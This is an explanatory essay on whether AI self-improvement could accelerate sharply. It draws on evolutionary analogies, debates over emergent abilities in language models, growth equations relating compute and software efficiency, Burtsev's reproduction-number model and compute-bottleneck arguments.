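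Researchers also disagree about whether the proportions stayed the same. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* describes a comparison of humans with seven other primate species, none of them apes. In all eight species, about 8% of the cortex's neurons were in the prefrontal region, which is important for planning. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Assessment of Prefrontal Cortex in Humans Relative to Nonhuman Primates*, used brain scans and found that the region's share of the cortex's grey matter is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees.

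A cell count also doesn't tell us how the cells are connected. Two computers with the same number of transistors can run very different programs. The counts are good evidence that humans did not acquire a wholly new kind of brain, but they don't prove that size alone made the difference.

### What made larger brains worth having

Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans was in the brain's algorithms, not its size alone. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Variation among living people also suggests that size alone is not enough. Brain size correlates only at about 0.3 with measured IQ, and some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent.

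Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of the human brain that better algorithms had made additional neurons more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking has little value, or extra neurons add little to thinking, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for other organs. But brains grew over human evolution. In this account, the extra hardware was partly a result of better software, which differs from an account in which hardware came first and new abilities followed.

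More hardware may also make an improved algorithm more valuable to an AI, just as a $1 million innovation that makes everything a company does 1% better is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Yudkowsky therefore thought that an AI design might begin to improve itself explosively "just by adding vastly more computing power". This is the closest he came to claiming that extra compute can change the form of growth, but he immediately said that he saw very little way to estimate its probability. He also dismissed attempts to predict AI from trends in computing power alone, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of hardware can do, so there is no constant threshold to calculate.

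In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky sketched how the brain's algorithms might have improved. Modelling others may have led to better models of oneself, and then to language. Language made politics possible, and politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. Each step made the next more likely, or as he put it, "we fell up the stairs". He admitted that this order was a guess and that he had only one case to go on.

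Natural selection could proceed at a steady pace and still produce a sudden gain in ability where several useful changes lay close together. Such a cascade ends when the nearby changes run out. If AI progress works like this, an observer who sees three advances in quick succession learns little about whether a fourth will follow.

### What natural selection rewarded

Paul Christiano objects to the comparison in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that natural selection did not favour technological ability in chimpanzees, because designing tools and accumulating knowledge did little to help them leave descendants. Fairly simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at both, but these changes benefited individuals too little to spread. When circumstances changed and such skills began to help individuals leave descendants, selection could improve them quickly. AI developers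 want useful systems all along, so he expects them to adopt any simple change that makes a system much more useful as soon as they find it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that steadily improves its products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very fast. A graph would show a jump in his algebra but not in his physics. Christiano argues more generally that whatever a process selects for tends to improve smoothly, while anything else may jump.

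Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people could also learn nuclear physics. A small change in design can evidently make a huge range of skills possible at once, and AI developers might come across such a change too. This example shows that broadly useful changes exist, but not that developers would get little benefit from partial versions of them first.

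In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo doubts that developers are as thorough as Christiano's argument requires. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of them. If researchers overlook a good idea while computers keep improving, the delay could make its eventual effect larger. This depends on whether compute and ideas are complements, meaning that an idea achieves more with more compute, or substitutes, meaning that more compute makes the idea less necessary. Ngo thinks they have probably shifted from substitutes to complements, because recent ideas mostly help researchers make use of compute. He gives a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI, but stresses how speculative such numbers are.

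He also proposed a thought experiment in which someone bred monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. The person who had imagined the physicist thought the monkeys would advance much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they wouldn't.

Christiano's objection greatly weakens the jump as evidence about how much warning AI would give. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* agrees that the example should not carry much weight. But a breeder who selected for civilisation from the start might still reach a generation in which knowledge began to build up by itself. The approach to a threshold can be smooth, as it was with Fermi's reactor.

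### Culture as a chain reaction

Hanson doubts that takeoffs will be sudden, but his account of human origins includes a threshold. In his interview with AI Impacts, he says that a person without culture is not much more capable than a chimpanzee. Humans stood apart because they could keep and add to what others had learned. To do this, they had to watch closely, map another person's movements onto their own, and control their hands and voices precisely. Hanson regards each of these abilities as a modest improvement on what chimpanzees can do. Together they took our ancestors past the threshold at which culture could accumulate, without any new brain architecture.

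Modest improvements could do this. Suppose each person who has a skill shows it to one other person, who copies it correctly with probability f. Counting the first person, the chain averages 1/(1 − f) people, the same sum that gave the total number of neutrons in a fading pile. Raising f from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the average length from 10 people to 20. Ngo cites research on the effect of copying fidelity.

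Suppose each person with the skill shows it to 1.1 others on average. At a fidelity of 0.90, each passes it on to 0.99 others, and the skill eventually dies out. At 0.95, each passes it on to 1.045 others and the skill can keep spreading, so a five-point gain in fidelity has changed the process in kind.

A commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. Different skills would therefore cross the threshold at different times, and the number of skills a group could keep might rise gradually. Ngo replied that fidelity matters more when some skills depend on others. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that each skill has a threshold but the culture as a whole doesn't have a sharp one.

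This is the best support for the threshold view from human evolution, but the threshold was in the accuracy of transmission, and brain size mattered only insofar as it improved that accuracy. Nearly all technological progress has come in the last ten thousand years, without any increase in brain size. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

Evolution slowly produced human learning, which then added abilities far faster than evolution could. Some writers expect AI to repeat this pattern, since training might also produce something that learns faster than the training itself. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the parallel. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, so passing knowledge on saved a great deal of learning. AI systems start out with much of humanity's written knowledge, and their developers can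 copy a trained model perfectly, so AI already has the gain that culture brought our ancestors. A similar jump in AI would have to come from reducing some other large loss.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Language models offer a more direct test, because developers have used much the same training method with more and more compute. The basic method rewards a model for predicting the next piece of a text. Skills such as arithmetic and translation are by-products of that training, so by Christiano's own reasoning they might improve in jumps even while prediction improves smoothly.

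Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 language models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction across a wide range of sizes, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise only at 68 billion.

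The difference between 13 and 68 billion parameters is already evidence against a fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues also found that a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance on some tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not. Better data or design can evidently change the point at which an ability appears, as Yudkowsky had expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model independently gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer. The model then completes the task correctly with probability p^10.

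| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of completing all ten | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.006 | 1.4 steps |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 3.1 steps |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 6.6 steps |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 13.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 69 steps |

The model's score rises steadily from 6 to 9.9 when each correct step earns credit. When only a perfect answer counts, the score stays near zero until p reaches about 0.8, then rises steeply. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with p = 0.6 will more often than not score zero and so appear to have no ability at all.

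Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth curve. On larger tests, the smaller models scored above zero. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option. The researchers also made abilities "emerge" in small image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

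This did not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The pattern remained with smoother scores.

By 2025 the debate had shifted from average performance to differences between individual models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, copies of the same size split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The probability of learning the task rose smoothly with size, but any single model could still make a real jump in performance.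 Companies usually train only one very large model because of the cost, so they see only one of the possible outcomes.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) objected to the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a system has acquired a new level of organisation, which scientists can describe in simpler terms than its parts. A sudden rise in a test score does not establish that. The dispute is now partly settled. Harsh scoring accounts for many of the reported jumps and a few seem to remain under better scoring, but neither kind proves that the model has started to work in a new way.

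The jumps that come from scoring can still matter a great deal in practice, because one false step invalidates a proof and one serious mistake can stop a program from running. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models could carry out a simple calculation when given the plan and the necessary facts. Larger models kept going correctly for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect at a single step. The models' errors also weren't independent, as the table assumes they are. Once a model had made mistakes, it became more likely to make others, so it did worse on long tasks than its single-step accuracy would predict.

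### From a new ability to faster growth

A sudden change in what a system can do doesn't show how the system is growing, as with the hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. A model's accuracy could rise more and more slowly and still pass the point at which a ten-step task becomes practical.

A new ability matters for self-improvement only if it helps to build the next system. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, it completes a ten-step task 5.6 times as often. When that task is writing a legal letter, AI research continues much as before, but when it is taking a machine-learning experiment from an idea to a usable result, the next improvement could come considerably sooner, provided there is enough compute to run the experiments.

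The effect may not last, though. Raising the accuracy from 95% to 99% makes the same experiments succeed only 1.5 times as often, and perfect accuracy would add another tenth or so. Research would speed up sharply as the ability arrived, then gain little more from it. Fitting the growth equation to data from the sharp speedup might give an exponent n above 1, but n would fall again once most experiments were succeeding.

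For the acceleration to continue, each increase in the length of tasks a model can complete would have to help AI research about as much as the last one did. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 50-step project about 60% of the time, and at 99.8% it can do the same with 250 steps. The resources needed for the extra accuracy would also have to grow no faster than the benefits.

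## In growth models, when does more compute change the form of growth?

Many recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. In AI, A usually means software efficiency. One simple measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, is how long a model must train to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026 that time had fallen by a factor of about 700, so A had risen by the same factor on this measure.

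The exponent λ describes how the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. Researchers working at the same time duplicate results and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If L stays constant, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so the rate halves when β is 1 and falls by about 29% when β is 0.5.

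With a constant number of researchers, the growth exponent n is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones thought technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it had allowed the population to grow exponentially.

AI changes the equation because software can itself supply research labour. The same paper sets L = C·A, where C is the compute that goes into research and A is the amount of research that each unit of compute can do. If 1,000 chips each do the work of two researchers, the developer has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. If better software doubles what each chip can do, it has 4,000. Substituting C·A for L gives

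dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This has the form dA/dt = b·A^n, with b = δ·C^λ and n = 1 + λ − β. Growth is super-exponential if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Compute appears in b but not in n, so adding chips cannot change the form of growth as long as λ and β stay the same. Replacing a fixed human workforce with one that grows as A grows did change the form, because it added λ to the exponent.

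The human population may have grown in a similar way. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years it had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size. More people produced more technology, which supported more people, and his model of this loop gave singular growth.

Chan and colleagues justify replacing L with C·A in two cases, the second of which needs an extra assumption. If software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI, the same chips can run proportionally more automated researchers. If it reduces the compute needed to train AI, the developer gets better researchers instead of more of them, and the replacement works only if each doubling of A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If better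 researchers are worth more than this, growth could be more explosive than the equation predicts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related point, that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion" and not an explosion of intelligence.

### Ten times the compute

Suppose λ is 0.6, δ is 1 and A starts at 1. Raising C from 1 to 10 multiplies b by 10^0.6, or about 4. The table shows the effect when the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly (β = 1) and when it rises more slowly (β = 0.5).

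| β | n | C | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.32 times as long | A = 56 at t = 10 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.32 times as long | A = 1,180 at t = 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 times as long | infinite at t = 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.93 times as long | infinite at t = 2.5 |

In both cases the extra compute makes everything happen about four times as soon. With β = 1, the developer with more chips is 21 times ahead at t = 10, and its lead eventually approaches a factor of about 32, far more than the tenfold difference in chips. Yet its doubling times lengthen in exactly the same ratio as its rival's, so it hasn't entered a new growth regime. Seeing this requires the sequence of doubling times, because the two values at t = 10 alone could suggest that it had.

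This result assumes that λ and β stay the same when compute rises, which there is reason to doubt. Chan and colleagues point out that some software improvements depend on scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but fairly small ones at low levels. A developer with more compute may therefore benefit from ideas that would hardly help one with less. If new ideas like this kept becoming useful as compute grew, they could offset some of the increasing difficulty of research. The equation would represent this as a lower β. A fall in β from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise n from 0.9 to 1.1.

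Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models on technologies growing by a few per cent a year. The models may not hold for workforces that multiply many times over, because some problems must be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

### Compute that keeps growing

A single delivery of chips is an artificial case, since developers add compute every year. The percentage growth rate of software in the model is δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). If λ is less than β, growing compute pushes this rate up and growing A pulls it down. When the two effects balance, software grows at

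λ/(β − λ) × the growth rate of compute

With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, the multiplier is 1.5, so if compute doubles every year, software doubles every eight months. Software then grows exponentially even though its own feedback (n = 0.6) is too weak to sustain this without growing compute.

Software growth stays exponential only as long as the supply of compute grows exponentially. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* calls this case, in which software progress relies on the growth of physical computing power, a "software fizzle". If compute stopped growing in the example above, the doubling time of software would lengthen from eight months to about two years within five years. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect exponential growth in effective compute to produce anywhere from linear to exponential growth in capability, and think only recursive self-improvement might make that growth super-exponential.

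Software growth can also look super-exponential before the balance is reached. Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year while software starts out growing at 10%. With the same λ and β, the growth rate of software rises to 31% after five years, 57% after ten and 74% after twenty, then levels off at 75%. Each doubling takes less time than the last for many years, but the cause is the growing supply of chips from outside. Shortening doubling times are good evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if compute is constant or the analyst has allowed for its growth.

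Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of compute. They concluded that feedback from automated AI researchers was probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. People who accept this analysis sometimes argue that because compute is growing exponentially, a software intelligence explosion is even more likely.

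The equation doesn't support that addition. Effective compute is C·A, so its growth rate is the growth rate of C plus the growth rate of A. For effective compute to grow super-exponentially, the sum must keep rising. Exponential growth in C contributes only a constant, so the growth rate of A would have to keep rising. If λ is greater than β, it does so even when C is fixed. If λ is less than β, it settles at the rate given above. Exponential compute growth leaves the dividing line at λ = β. (Exactly on the line it does make a difference, because software then grows as an exponential of an exponential, but λ and β would have to be precisely equal.)

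Critics of this argument say that more compute lets people run more experiments and so find more good algorithms. It also allows larger experiments, which may reveal algorithms that need a lot of compute at first but scale well. Those algorithms might then help to produce more chips. The critics add that with plenty of compute, a loop could be quite inefficient and still take off. A defender replies that a loop through chip production is a different and much slower kind of explosion, and that there is no evidence yet of AI accelerating it.

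The reply works well for chip factories, which would make C part of the loop, and for the number of experiments, if C^λ already includes their effect. It works less well for the size of experiments, because the simple equation leaves out algorithms that researchers can discover or use only at large scale. If there are many such algorithms, compute could affect n. The point about inefficient loops is also stronger than the reply suggests, because the condition λ > β applies once AI does all the research, and compute can affect how soon that happens.

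Growing compute can still bring an explosion forward. In the case with β = 0.5, doubling compute every unit of time moves the infinite point from t = 10 to about t = 3.9. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates count only gains from software, and the paper notes that growing compute would drive additional progress.

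### Why the pace of research cancels out

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences approaches the problem differently. He asks whether a small extra gain in capability grows or fades as it passes through later rounds of research. With p for the baseline pace of research, his model is

dx/dt = p·f(x)·e^Φ

Capability, x, is on a logarithmic scale, so it rises by 1 when the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks falls by a factor of about 2.7. The function f(x) falls as further progress becomes harder, and e^Φ is the boost AI gives to research. This boost depends on the AI's capability a little earlier, because improvements take time to reach the systems researchers use.

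Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path. Its better AI speeds up research, by an amount that Burtsev calls a for each unit of extra capability. Only a share of this benefit, χ, survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. Meanwhile the laboratory faces harder problems than it otherwise would, and σ measures how quickly they harden. The recursive reproduction number compares the two effects:

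recursive reproduction number = χa/σ

If it is above 1, the laboratory's lead grows from cycle to cycle. If it is below 1, the lead shrinks.

This number does not depend on the laboratory's speed of advance, v, because faster research brings both better tools and harder problems sooner. Ignoring the delay, the lead changes at a rate of v·(χa − σ). With χa = 1.5 and σ = 2, it shrinks at a rate of 5% per unit of time when v is 0.1, and at 50% when v is 1. If χa is 2.5 instead, it grows at the same rates.

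This is the same result as before in different notation. If x is the logarithm of A and there is no delay, the research equation becomes dx/dt = δ·C^λ·e^((λ−β)x). Here χa is λ, σ is β, and Burtsev's number is λ/β, which is r. Compute, C, appears only in the baseline pace, δ·C^λ.

Burtsev compared how capability changes over time in four scenarios that differ only in the feedback strength a. He set present capability at 0 and the limit of current research methods at 1, with AGI (AI with broadly human competence) at 0.5 and ASI (AI well beyond that) at 0.8. In his baseline, AGI takes 24 years, roughly in line with surveys of experts. He set the delay at half a year. The share χ starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1, while progress becomes rapidly harder near the limit. The peak values in the table follow from his formulas.

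| Scenario | a | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-sustaining | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Feedback too weak to sustain itself still brings ASI forward by 22 years. In the weakly self-sustaining scenario, the number stays above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, well short of AGI. The capability gained in that period still brings ASI forward by more than 70 years. The number eventually falls below 1 in every scenario because σ rises without limit near the frontier. A new scientific idea could move the frontier outwards and start another self-sustaining period.

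The figures also show how strong feedback differs from faster research. Without feedback, the wait between AGI and ASI is three times as long as the wait for AGI. Doubling the pace of research halves both waits, so AGI arrives after 12 years and ASI after 48. In the weakly self-sustaining scenario, AGI arrives after about 13 years and ASI after only 25. The two projects would look much alike when they reached AGI and would differ noticeably only afterwards. This is why Burtsev considers rapid progress poor evidence that a loop has become self-sustaining.

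These are illustrations rather than forecasts, as Burtsev acknowledges that no direct measurements constrain a, the rise of χ or the hardening of the frontier, and that he chose values to produce distinct kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI on his scale are also arbitrary. v cancels regardless of these choices, but this requires extra resources to affect only the pace of research.

### Where compute could enter the reproduction number

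Burtsev makes an exception for compute that increases the share of gains that gets through, strengthens AI's contribution to research or shortens the development cycle. He writes that such compute can change the feedback. Suppose a is 3, σ is 2, and a laboratory can use only half the benefits of its AI (χ = 0.5) because it lacks the capacity to test them. The reproduction number is then 0.75. If more experiment compute raised χ to 0.8, the number would rise to 1.2, and the loop would become self-sustaining without a new research method.

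More compute could also have the opposite effect, depending on how it is used. Human reviewers, secure places to run code and experimental capacity can become overloaded as research increases. If a developer used its new chips to run more AI researchers without expanding these other parts of the research process, χ might fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and χa/σ from 0.75 to 0.45. Shortening the cycle would affect how fast gains grow but would not change χa/σ.

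Connections between laboratories can do what a faster pace cannot. Imagine two laboratories in which each unit of extra capability reproduces 0.7 units at home and 0.4 at the other laboratory. Neither could sustain growth alone, but together each unit leads to 1.1 more. Burtsev compares three such networks:

| Network | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
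| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

In Burtsev's model, the competing blocs put in 50% more effort than the open ecosystem and reach AGI first, but the open ecosystem reaches ASI first because its members pass on more of their improvements. The blocs also have a delay twice as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing improvements. Still, it shows how a project with more resources could be overtaken by one with stronger feedback.

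### Losses that compute can outweigh

None of these equations includes a term for the loss of past research progress. Adding one produces a threshold that compute can cross. The results in this part are derived from the growth equation, not taken from a published model of AI.

Suppose that research produces gains of b·A² but a fixed proportion of capability is constantly being lost:

dA/dt = b·A² − A

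Losses might occur because code stops working when nobody maintains it, or because improvements tuned to one model don't carry over to the next. If A starts at 1, the gains start at b and the losses start at 1. With b = 0.5, A falls to 0.54 by t = 1 and to 0.24 by t = 2. With b = 2, A rises and becomes infinite at t = 0.69. If λ is 0.6, this fourfold increase in b takes about ten times as much compute.

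*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives two general conditions for singular growth, which explain the difference. The total time needed to climb through all higher levels must be finite, and growth must be positive at every level from the starting point upwards. In this example, growth is positive only when A is above 1/b. The system starts at A = 1, which is below the threshold of 2 when b = 0.5 but above the threshold of 0.5 when b = 2.

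A loss does not create an explosive threshold in every system. The outcome depends on the exponent of the gains.

| Equation | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = b·A^0.5 − A | falls to 0.25 and stays there | rises to 4 and stays there |
| dA/dt = b·A − A | fades away | grows exponentially |
| dA/dt = b·A² − A | fades away | infinite at t = 0.69 |

When the exponent is below 1, more compute only raises the level at which growth stops. When it is exactly 1, enough extra compute can turn decay into exponential growth, as adding bricks did in Fermi's pile, which follows the same equation. Compute can turn fading into singular growth only if the exponent is already above 1 and losses are holding the system back.

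In that last case, a temporary increase in compute can be enough to start runaway growth that continues after the extra compute is gone. Suppose b rises to 2 at the start and returns to 0.5 when the developer gives up the extra chips. If the developer gives them up at t = 0.3, A has reached only 1.54, which is below the threshold of 2, and it fades again. If the developer keeps them until t = 0.5, A reaches 2.85 and continues to grow after they are gone, becoming infinite at about t = 1.7.

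It is doubtful that this describes AI well. Trained models do not wear out, developers can copy them exactly, and published results remain available. Chips do fail and become obsolete, but that reduces C, and replacing them takes money more than research. Losses would hold back a leading developer only if they were about as large as the gains from its research. This seems unlikely while AI is improving quickly, though it could happen to a small project whose software goes out of date faster than the project can improve it.

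### When AI does most of the research

A more realistic way for compute to change the form of growth starts with people still doing much of the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. He defines "crossover" as the point after which most of this effort comes from the system itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses Google to show how far away crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save only 0.05% of their time.

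The research equation can include crossover if H human researchers work alongside the AI, so that L = H + C·A. The results that follow are again derivations. While C·A is much smaller than H, the workforce is nearly constant and n is close to 1 − β. When C·A is much larger, n is close to 1 + λ − β. In between, it is

n = 1 − β + λ × AI's share of research labour

The change is gradual and is half complete when C·A equals H, which is Bostrom's crossover. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, n is 0.8 at that point and reaches 1 when AI does five-sixths of the work.

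Suppose human researchers alone would give dA/dt = A^0.5, with A starting at 1. The table compares two developers. The first has AI that initially does 1% as much research as its human researchers. The second has ten times as much compute, so its AI starts at 10%.

| AI labour at the start | AI matches human labour | n reaches 1 | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of human labour | t = 15 (A = 100) | t = 27 (A = 500) | t = 111 |
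| 10% of human labour | t = 3.5 (A = 10) | t = 7.2 (A = 50) | t = 34 |

In this example, more compute changes the form of growth as well as its speed. At a software level of A = 100, the developer with less compute has n = 0.80 and the developer with more has n = 1.05. As A doubles to 200, the growth rate falls from 15% to 14% for the first developer and rises from 42% to 44% for the second. Giving the first developer the extra chips at A = 100 would make its doubling times shorten instead of lengthen, as the threshold view predicts.

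However, the first developer would have reached the same form of growth later without the chips, because its human researchers keep improving the software. Compute makes the change happen sooner, but whether it happens at all depends on λ and β. If β is 1 and λ is still 0.6, n rises only from 0 to 0.6 as AI takes over the research, and no amount of compute makes growth super-exponential.

Much also depends on the assumption, built into the sum H + C·A, that AI can do anything a human researcher does. Suppose instead that AI can do only a fixed 60% of the research work and people must do the rest. In a common economic model of this case, the growth exponent n is 1 − β + 0.6·λ, or 0.86 with the values above, and compute again affects only the coefficient. More chips speed up the automated tasks but don't automate new ones. The exponent rises only when AI learns to do more of the work, and it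 passes 1 when AI can do more than five-sixths of it. Compute would help raise the exponent only to the extent that it produced more capable AI.

*Superintelligence 6* argues that a sudden supply of hardware probably would not take a project to crossover, because if chips were cheap and useful, developers would have bought them before their AI reached human level. It adds that buying them gives only a one-time gain. But chips may become much more useful once AI can do whole research tasks, which would give developers a reason to move existing chips from other work into research. In the example above, a developer that moved enough chips to raise C tenfold could pass the point where n reaches 1.

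A change in the form of growth may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which occur when AI speeds up some parts of AI development but not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Progress could accelerate while the improvable process was still expensive, then stall once the other process made up nearly all the remaining cost.

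## Can scarce compute hold back a loop that more compute would release?

Experiments may be the part of AI research that AI cannot make much cheaper. Testing a new idea for training models means training some models, which takes compute however good the idea is. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to the case he had made with Daniel Eth for a software explosion.

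In his version of the objection, better planning gets more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. The sceptic argues that progress on a fixed stock of chips would then slow down rather than continue at a high, steady speed, because ideas keep getting harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last.

Small experiments use little compute, so whether scarce compute can hold back the loop depends heavily on how well their results predict those of large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. It adds that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research.

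### A cap on the speed of research

Economists use production functions to describe how much output a combination of inputs yields. The one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is the speed of research, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. Each equals 1 today, and the one-half coefficients give compute and labour equal weight. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When s is below 1, compute and labour are complements, like ovens and cooks. A kitchen with one oven gains little from a tenth cook. When s is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

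Davidson considers the case where ρ is −0.2 and s is 0.83. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and F approaches (½)^−5·K, or 32·K. With today's compute, an unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, could therefore speed up research by at most a factor of 32. Doubling the compute raises this cap to 64 but doesn't remove it. If s is above 1, L^ρ and F both grow without limit as labour grows.

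| AI labour | Speed, s = 0.83 | Speed, s = 0.83, twice the compute | Speed, s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 96 |
| 1 million | 24 | 45 | 42,000 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 64 | no limit |

When compute and labour are complements, extra compute becomes more valuable as labour becomes plentiful. Doubling compute speeds up research by 40% at today's level of labour and by 91% with a million times as much labour.

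The cap depends heavily on s. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate of s for American manufacturing is about 0.7. The last column of the next table, calculated from the formula, gives the labour needed to reach half the maximum speed.

| s | ρ | Maximum speed | Labour needed for half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
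| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 14,000 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 2.5 million |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 280 billion |

With the manufacturing value, research would get close to its maximum speed almost as soon as AI took over the work, but with a value of 0.91, that limit might never matter in practice.

### Growth under the cap

A cap on speed also affects the form of growth. The results in this part are derivations that combine the formula with the growth equation. Suppose AI does all the thinking, so that L grows in proportion to software efficiency, A, while K stays fixed. With F in place of L, the equation becomes dA/dt = δ·F^λ·A^(1−β), and the growth exponent is

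n = 1 − β + λ × labour's share

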